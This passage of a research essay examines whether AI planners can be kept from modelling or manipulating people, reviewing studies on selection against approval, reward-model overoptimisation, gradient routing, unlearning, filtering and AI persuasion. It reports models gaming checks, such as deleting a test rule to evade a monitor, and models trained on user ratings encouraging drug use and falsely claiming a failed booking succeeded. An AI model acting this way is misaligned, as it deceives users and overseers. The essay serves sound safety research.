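Non-interference keeps knowledge of people out of the solver, but the council judges the output of the whole system. Suppose the human model predicts which designs the council will approve and forwards one of those if there is one. In the earlier audit example, 27% of designs looked good to the council, and a third of those were good. If the solver drafts ten designs, at least one will look good in about 96% of cases (1 − 0.73¹⁰). About 32% of the forwarded designs are good, and the council's approval raises that only to 33%. The audit is therefore nearly worthless, even though the solver passes the non-interference test perfectly.

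An independent audit needs its own non-interference property. The delivered design must stay the same if only the facts about how the council judges change. A human model that scores designs by how long residents would travel can meet this requirement, but one that predicts the council's votes cannot. Translation can also fail if designers train the translator on the council's votes, because it will learn to specify whatever wins votes, and the solver will build it without any information about why it was specified.

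Scoring is still much weaker than training, because it can only choose among designs that the solver happens to produce. The size of its effect follows from a short calculation. Rank everything the solver might produce by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and assume that no two designs tie. A single random design is equally likely to have any rank *u*. The best of *n* designs has rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

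∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits each. Ties can only reduce it. For *n* = 1,024, the limit is 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

That is small only on average, and selection can have a huge effect on a rare design. Suppose one design in 500 happens to have its worst flaw where the council never looks, and therefore scores higher than any other.

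| Designs to choose from | Largest shift in nats | Chance that the council receives the flawed design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 87% |

The solver didn't intend the flaw to escape notice. The human model found it simply by looking for approval.

However, choosing the best of *n* designs can't make any outcome more than *n* times as likely. If the solver would produce a particular elaborate deception only once in a billion designs, choosing from 1,024 raises the chance to about one in a million at most. A deception tailored to nine council members is probably far rarer than one in a billion if the solver has no information about them. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from what scored well in the last. A designer who wants to use predictions of approval at all should therefore use them to choose from a few finished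 designs, and keep them out of training.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A human model that predicts approval also makes mistakes, and a search for high scores tends to find them. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of *n* answers, the change in the true score followed

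*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which takes four times as many nats. If choosing from 10 designs gave the best results, choosing from about 740 would be no better than taking one at random. Larger reward models, trained on more data, could withstand more optimisation.

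*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the scoring component misses one kind of fault. The language model Qwen3-8B had to combine lists of numbers into a target. It returned both its solution and the program for testing it, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor recognised only one form of this cheating, the substitution of a test that anything would pass.

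When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor flagged, the model stopped substituting tests. Instead, it deleted the rule that each number could be used only once in about 26% of cases, up from 1.6% before the training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Since the monitor did not flag these deletions, a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

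The judge in this experiment was a program, so the model could exploit the judge's flaws without any information about people. But a reward model of the council will have flaws too, and training against it can teach a solver to exploit them even if nobody tells the solver that a council exists.

### Putting a capability in a removable part

A solver and a human model may both need language and a lot of general knowledge, so building them separately would duplicate much of the training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to divide a single network instead. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout a network in response to each piece of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes one designated region. After training, developers delete that region, which ideally removes the network's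 knowledge of the subject.

In one test, the researchers used a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict those stories. When they labelled all of those stories, leaving them out of the training data worked best. When they labelled only some, gradient routing worked better, although it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

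Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once a region begins to specialise in a subject, the network also uses that region for unlabelled text on the subject, so it is less likely to learn the subject elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one place and found that "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida" were represented there too. They also routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After they deleted that region and briefly retrained the model, its prediction error (measured in nats per word fragment) was 0.18 higher on text related to bioweapons but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

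Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocked the adjustments more strictly and measured how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove the knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was equivalent to 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this comparison had just 64 million parameters.

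Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a somewhat larger model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method for making a trained model forget. The routing reduced training efficiency by about 5%. They expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. In a divided planner, a solver cleared of all knowledge about people could likewise learn about the council from a folder of letters attached to its specification.

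*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a network with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination of them, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, these versions closely matched models trained without the excluded subjects, and the removal became more effective as the models grew.

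But the removal was far from complete. In a test with only half the data labelled, a model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled text did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. Some of the remaining ability presumably comes from general knowledge of language. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later training on human feedback. This matters a great deal for a solver, because such training would give it new information about people after the developers had deleted what it had before.

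Ward and colleagues used the same idea with their monitor, which recognised only some ways of cheating. They added two parts to the network, one to keep and one to discard. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the part to discard, while other answers updated both. The monitor didn't affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. They also trained the part to keep on separate programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. With both parts in place, the network substituted tests in up to 38% of cases. After the researchers deleted the part to discard, the model hardly cheated at all, even in ways that the monitor couldn't recognise, and it solved 16 percentage points more of the problems than before training. When they instead updated both parts on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

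This is the most promising result for a divided planner, because the designers of a real one will also have imperfect monitors. If a monitor could recognise some flattering proposals, training might concentrate the tendency to flatter in a part that the city deletes before using the planner, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Knowledge of people

None of these gradient routing experiments was designed to isolate knowledge of people. The nearest evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which examines the internal organisation of six ordinary language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, trained without gradient routing. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, the researchers identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. Two tasks of the same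 kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the models on the others. Disabling the neurons for a social task, such as inferring that somebody will be angry when a colleague takes credit for their work, reduced accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percentage points and on non-social tasks by 2.0. Social reasoning therefore seems to be partly separate already. But 7.9 points was the smallest drop within any category in the study, compared with 32 points for formal reasoning, so social reasoning may be more spread out and harder to remove.

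Developers can remove some capabilities cleanly from a finished model. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), removing a small set of parameters reduced three models' scores on a programming test to zero, but the models could still use language. Removing the same number of other parameters of similar magnitude did not stop them from writing code. An understanding of people is harder to isolate than programming, because programming has its own notation and most text contains no code.

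Gradient routing also needs labels, and it is unclear which texts should count as being about people. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and the four special subjects in Roland and colleagues' main experiment added 1% to the general data, but almost everything people write contains information about people. Even a manual on tunnel drainage reflects what its author thought readers would misunderstand. If developers routed all such text to the removable region, the solver would have little left to learn from. If they routed only psychology, fiction and gossip, they would depend on absorption to capture the rest. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that can separate capabilities that overlap this much. For now, training the solver from the start on measurements and simulations, as AlphaFold was trained on proteins, is a more credible way to build the divided system,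 but it limits the design to tasks that have such data.

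## Do capable systems rebuild the model that was withheld?

A solver trained only on measurements still learns from a world people have built. Its maps show where people live and where earlier engineers put stations, and the task reveals something about whoever set it. If the solver can use such evidence to model the people behind it, withholding knowledge of people only delays the problem. A planner limited to coarse models depends on keeping that knowledge out of its other components, a divided planner on keeping it out of the solver, and a science-only system behind a formal interface on keeping it out entirely.

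### Traces of people in tasks and rooms

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract puzzles carry traces of people, especially if their designers tuned them to stand in for human problems. A transit problem reveals much more. A specification that requires a train every four minutes at eight in the morning and every twenty at midnight implies that passengers sleep at night and start work at a fixed hour.

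Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested how much a program can learn about a person's preferences from such traces. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot has never watched her, but it finds the vase intact even though she has been walking around the room. That would be surprising if she didn't care about vases.

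For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have, the program calculates

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

where s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and the sum covers everything Alice might have done beforehand. It then picks the preferences that make s₀ most likely. Suppose half the convenient routes go through the vase and Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she were indifferent, the vase would have survived with a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If she cares about it, it would almost certainly have survived.

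In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase and a fragile toy train. It also harvested apples without instructions, because it inferred from two apples already in a basket that Alice wanted them picked. When a battery was missing and the train was still running, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the other battery. Robots using two rival methods, which only discouraged changes to the room, never harvested an apple. But the robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because she would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it.

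The researchers had told the robot how the room worked, which features might matter and that Alice was a noisily rational chooser. A solver with no concept of a person would first have to work out that something with goals had been in the room. According to *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020), agents can pick up the preferences of humans in their environment without being designed to, so this first step may be possible.

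The robot also learned what Alice wanted, but not how to fool her. This is less reassuring when a planner can read the city's archives. If the networks that past councils approved often have bad ventilation shafts but never bad platforms, the planner could infer that nobody checks the shafts.

### Putting scattered hints together

A model can infer a censored fact from evidence left in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. The models did consistently better than chance when asked which city it was, which country it was in or what people ate there. They could identify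 City 50337 as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no training example gave its real name.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but both were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about this kind of inference. Both papers tested models that are now far behind the best, so the failures are weak evidence about current systems. The successes also depended on what the models had already learned. A model that had never learned where Paris is could not have named it from any number of distances.

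A model can learn a lot from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data. That paper is about data quality, not censorship, but it suggests that larger models learn more from the text a filter misses.

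### Christiano's case against hiding

A system trained to answer questions may learn to answer honestly, or it may learn to predict what its trainers would say, which earns the same score whenever the trainers are right. Christiano asked in 2021 whether hiding information about people from the system could solve this problem, since a system that cannot predict people might have to answer honestly.

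He described two ways in which a system could come to predict its trainers, one of which is to reuse a human model that it already has for another purpose. Complete ignorance of people would prevent this, but he thought some leakage was inevitable, because human artefacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. This leakage favours a system that predicts its trainers over an honest one, which may have no use for such hints.

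A system can also rebuild the withheld model by learning how people get from observations to beliefs. Suppose a broken sensor reports that a flooded tunnel is dry, and the engineers mark "dry" as the correct answer. The system can learn from each marked answer how engineers read their instruments. Christiano concluded that hiding information cannot prevent this, because the training itself supplies what the system needs.

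Christiano's worry about "security through obscurity" is more general. Hiding facts about people stops protecting anyone once an improving system works them out, whereas a good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows everything about how it works except the key. Christiano strongly preferred approaches that would work even if the system had a good model of people and of its own training. He sometimes hoped that adding other AI systems could make training too complex for the system to predict easily. He said he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed.

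He also allowed that moderate leakage might be fine, although it would make him uncomfortable. For systems of limited ability, this is a decent reply to his own argument, but an archive that is harmless with one planner can reveal a lot to a more capable successor. Suppose a planner needs 100 bits of information about the council to predict its votes well. If it can extract a hundredth of a bit from each approved design, it needs 10,000 designs, more than any city has. A planner that extracts ten times as much from each design needs 1,000, and one that extracts a hundred times as much needs only 100, assuming the designs contain that much information.

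### User models that nobody designed

Ordinary writing reveals a lot about its author. A test comment in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) mentions only that vending machines are built into apartment walls "here", and the correct inference is Tokyo. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), GPT-4 read a gym trainer's comments with many words blanked out and guessed from the frequent mentions of workouts and gyms that he was a personal trainer. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple programs can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

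*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats this ability as well established, but in its own case study, six leading models misjudged an author's age with poorly calibrated confidence. Such guesses also require background knowledge, so a model with no information about Tokyo could not use the vending machines as a clue.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. Language models simulated users of different ages, sexes, education levels and social classes in 13,900 conversations. The researchers trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to predict these traits from the chatbot's internal activity. On conversations left out of training, the probes' best accuracy was between 94% and 98%.

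The chatbot also used this information. The researchers changed its internal representation of the user and compared its answers to 30 questions for each trait. A second model correctly matched the answers to the kind of user in 93 to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were none.

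A trial with 19 real users is weaker evidence. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. But all 19 users had degrees, 11 were women and at least 17 were aged 18 to 34. Guessing "college-educated adult woman" for every user would have scored at least 82%.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about a user's intentions affect whether it refuses a request, even when the wording stays the same. Models trained independently by different developers also represented users in similar ways. Training on human text therefore seems to produce a user model even if nobody wants one. Designers who add a whitelist of coarse human models to a language model would also have to remove the unlisted one it already contains.

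### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but most seem to only hide it. One such method trains the model to do badly on a subject. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested several methods and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever the model remained good at other tasks.

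Recovering unlearned knowledge can take very little effort. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, sometimes raised an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold by rephrasing a question or showing the model five examples first. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. If a city used unlearning to remove its planning system's knowledge of people, later training the system on tunnel drainage might accidentally bring that knowledge back. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's other abilities.

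The ability to reason about other minds may be especially hard to remove on its own. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) traced performance on theory-of-mind tests to an extremely small set of parameters, but those parameters also affected how the models kept track of context and understood language.

### How long a filtered model stays ignorant

Keeping the knowledge out from the start works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The resulting models did no better than chance on questions for which they had to rate each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

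The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models used well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text helped, but no combination withstood both extra training and a passage with the answer. Adding false documents about the subject to the training data often made the filtered models score higher on the real questions, possibly because the documents helped them guess. In a divided planner, it might therefore be better to keep even misleading letters about the council away from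 the solver.

Other experiments use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model given 1/7,000 of the training, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. But larger models needed proportionally less retraining to catch up.

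Although medical content had been filtered from their training data, a simple probe could also distinguish medical tokens from others nearly as well in the filtered models as in ordinary ones. It did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar text. If so, a solver without knowledge of people might still represent the limits of its knowledge, which could help it find what is missing if it had a reason to look.

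In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needs before it predicts such articles as well as an unfiltered model does. They also tested suppression, which regularly interrupts the original training to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

| What the researchers did | Millions of tokens to catch up: 113 million parameters | Millions of tokens to catch up: 1.03 billion parameters |
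|---|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtered documents, then applied unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtered individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtered documents and suppressed medicine during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

After ordinary document filtering, the larger model needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up, about the length of a book. Its original training used around 20 billion tokens. After suppression, it needed twenty times as much medical text, still only about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training.

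These figures look much worse than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model can learn enough style and vocabulary from one book to predict the text of medical articles better, but still not know enough to answer difficult questions. Calling a model ignorant therefore means little unless the test matches the danger. For a solver, the ability to predict which flaws a council member will miss would matter more than the ability to write like her.

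### Why this is only indirect evidence

All these filters removed technical facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems, because models represent them differently.

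Knowledge of people seems to include both precise facts and general patterns. How a particular council member voted on the last tram line is a precise fact, found in a few documents that a filter could remove. People's dislike of admitting mistakes in public is a general pattern, implicit in novels, apologies, legal disputes and many emails. Filtering may therefore keep a solver ignorant of individual people but still leave it with a good understanding of people in general, if it learns from human text at all. This is a guess from experiments on other subjects, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

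### The examiner's problem

Testing it would require a way to measure what a system knows about people. Garrabrant had considered mutual information as a measure, but it has a basic flaw for this purpose. The mutual information between a fact X and a system S is

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone examines the system and H(X | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This works for the nationality of loan applicants. If half of them are Welsh and half are English, H(X) is 1 bit, and a system whose internal state always reveals the nationality scores 1 bit. But people's dislike of admitting mistakes is the same every time anyone trains a system. Since there is no uncertainty about it to begin with, H(X) is zero and so is the mutual information, even if the system has the fact stored in plain English.

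As Christiano pointed out, researchers cannot repeat the training process in many worlds where people are different. They might instead train a second network, an examiner, to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and train the system until the examiner fails. But if the examiner already has those facts, its correct answers don't show that the system has them too. If it starts without them, researchers have to train it on questions about people, and it may learn the answers from that training. Limiting the examiner's time or computing power could prevent this, but then the system might hold the knowledge in a form too complicated for the examiner to extract.

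Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem because age and education vary between users. The non-interference test for a divided planner works similarly because engineers can replace one council with another. Neither method detects knowledge of what all councils have in common. Researchers could vary even human nature by training copies of a system in simulated cities, each with a different invented psychology for its inhabitants. That would show whether a design leaks, but only for inhabitants much simpler than real people.

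### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing how fast systems learn avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers would train two systems of the same size for the same length of time, one on physical data and data about people, the other on an equal amount of physical data alone. They would then train both to predict something about people that neither had seen, such as how strangers vote on proposals. The proposals would be encoded as numbers so that skill with language gave neither system an advantage. The researchers would also train a previously untrained network of the same size on the same task.

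Because all three receive identical lessons, differences in speed have to come from what they learned before. One possible score for the system without human data is

ln(n₀/n₁) / ln(n₀/n₂)

where n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples that the untrained network, the system without human data and the system with it need to reach the same accuracy. A score of 0 means that the system without human data had no head start, and a score of 1 means that withholding the data achieved nothing. If the three need 1,000,000, 100,000 and 1,000 examples, the score is 1/3.

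Some of that third may reflect general skill at learning. To find out how much, the researchers could have the systems predict the behaviour of invented creatures with an inhuman psychology, adjusting the creatures so that the untrained network again needs a million examples. If the system without human data needs 100,000 examples for the creatures as well, its head start had nothing to do with people. If it needs 300,000, it had probably learned something specifically about humans from its physical data.

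Testing systems of only one size would not be enough, because Christiano's worry is about systems that keep improving. If the score stayed near zero as the systems grew, ignorance would look like a reasonable safeguard for at least the next generation. If it rose steadily, researchers could estimate when the safeguard would fail. They should also repeat the test with a few pages about people in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave no protection when the information was supplied that way.

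Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest models on five graphics processors, so a small version of this experiment would not need a major laboratory. Assembling the physical data would be harder, because it has to be varied enough to produce a capable system, but every city map and factory log contains traces of the people the system is supposed to know nothing about.

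## How much knowledge of people does manipulation require?

Limiting an AI to a coarse model of people protects them from manipulation only if manipulation requires a detailed model. Suppose an AI transit planner has an incentive to get a bad network approved. It might use knowledge of an individual, such as that one council member never reads appendices. It might use general knowledge of human psychology, such as people's tendency to trust proposals full of figures. Or it might know only which networks score well. If networks with badly ventilated tunnels have always scored well, the planner can keep proposing them without representing anyone's reasons for the scores, or even that people do the scoring.

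Restricted designs withhold these kinds of knowledge to very different degrees. A model that describes a commuter with two numbers leaves out most psychology and most individual detail, while filtering the training text probably removes mainly individual detail. Neither stops a system trained on people's approval from learning how they score it.

The best evidence on knowledge of individuals comes from persuasion experiments, in which researchers tell a language model to change someone's mind and vary the information it has about that person. Persuasion is not always manipulation, since honestly presented facts can also change minds. But the experiments show which knowledge would help a system that had a reason to manipulate.

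### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant's opponent was either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to argue more convincingly.

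When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that they agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person without the data. This well-known figure combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of providing the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so giving GPT-4 the data seems to have raised the odds by about 49%.

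Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant, then discovered a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of the odds. Only 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data and 150 when it did not, which is too few to settle the question. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still wrongly attributed the whole 81.2% to personalisation.

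### A much larger test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised the conversations by putting the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it in the prompt, by training models on conversations that included that information and nine demographic and political facts, or by using a reward model with access to all of these details to choose the replies.

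| What changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| A reward model chose the replies of proprietary models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| A reward model chose the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

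No method of personalising added more than one point to the shift in opinion, whereas a model prompted only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points.

General psychology had mixed results. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the basic prompt. But the reward model in the table is also a human model. It was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind, then picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. It made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The open models therefore gained more persuasiveness from predictions of what works on people in general than from information about the listener.

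### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once the 81.2% is set aside. The two studies also use different units. Assuming that opinions in the larger study had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 0.43 points would equal 0.017 standard deviations. Statistical models of odds usually assume a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81, so the odds would rise by a factor of e^(0.017 × 1.81), or about 3%. That increase lies inside the interval in Salvi and colleagues' correction, so their study, which was too small to detect an effect of this size, did not rule one out.

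Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates because GPT-4 had less room to argue. Salvi and colleagues limited it to one or two sentences in each of three stages. In the larger study, conversations lasted seven turns on average, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to use facts. Suppose each argument independently has a 10% chance of moving a particular listener. If the arguments are chosen blindly, at least one will work 27% of the time with three arguments and 93% of the time with 25. Knowing which arguments suit the listener therefore helps more when the speaker can make only a few.

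In both studies, the model without personal data could still read everything the participant wrote. Chatbots infer a user's age and education from ordinary conversation, so the studies compared a model that was given personal data with one that had to infer some of it. Neither study shows how persuasive a model would be if it had no information about the participant.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across 1,788 participants that messages were more influential when ChatGPT had matched them to a person's psychological profile. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points but no evidence that tailored messages beat a single generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, had also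 found no benefit from demographic tailoring, but warned that this might be a lower bound on what later models could do. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that psychological information may help where demographic facts do not.

Tailoring a message to a wrong profile can work less well than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies in which donation appeals that AI had tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. A planner that has to guess what the council's members are like from a coarse model might therefore do better to treat them all alike.

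### Winning with facts

Models can persuade people even though knowledge of the individual adds so little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. The AI beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9.

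The researchers instructed the AI to supply information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. That is a correlation between averages, but together with the experiment it makes a strong case that the AI's advantage came from volume.

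Whether claims were true mattered surprisingly little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. In 71% of the conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but this did not make them more persuasive.

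The same approach gave the AI a significant lead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. In a separate experiment, the AI used concrete facts about what donations achieve and raised average gifts to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But even a temporary effect could influence a decision made soon afterwards, such as a city council vote the same evening.

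These results are a problem for designers of an AI transit planner, because the material most useful for influencing a council may be what they want the planner to have. A planner that knows nothing about the council members can still make 37 claims about tunnels that they would have trouble checking. Removing the members' biographies from its files would probably reduce its influence much less than limiting its report to 50 words.

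### What feedback can teach

A system can learn to manipulate people without instructions if its training rewards manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

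In one version, only 2% of the users who came to the model for therapy rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and treated the others normally. The researchers had made this fairly easy by giving vulnerable users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and giving the others backgrounds that implied independence.

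Limiting the detail a model has about individual users could help a lot in this case. Suppose harmful encouragement gains the model one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anybody else. Encouragement then raises the model's expected score only if the probability that the user is vulnerable, given what the model can detect, is above 50%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that cannot tell users apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per user by encouraging everyone.

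| What the model can see, for 1,000 users of whom 20 are vulnerable | Vulnerable users flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged user is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign shown by 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of others | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| A sign shown by 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of others | 18 | 10 | 64% |

With the cruder sign, training would favour good behaviour towards everyone. But this protection would fail if a vulnerable user's approval were worth three points instead of one, because the model would then need to be only 25% sure that a user was vulnerable, and the cruder sign would be enough for that.

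A model can falsely tell users that a booking succeeded without knowing anything about them individually, because none of them can see that it failed. The model also doesn't need to know why people like good news, since it can learn from the ratings which reply earns approval. One-step training would not prevent this, because the lie and the approval come in the same step.

Attempts to fix the trained models only partly worked. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. They also often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

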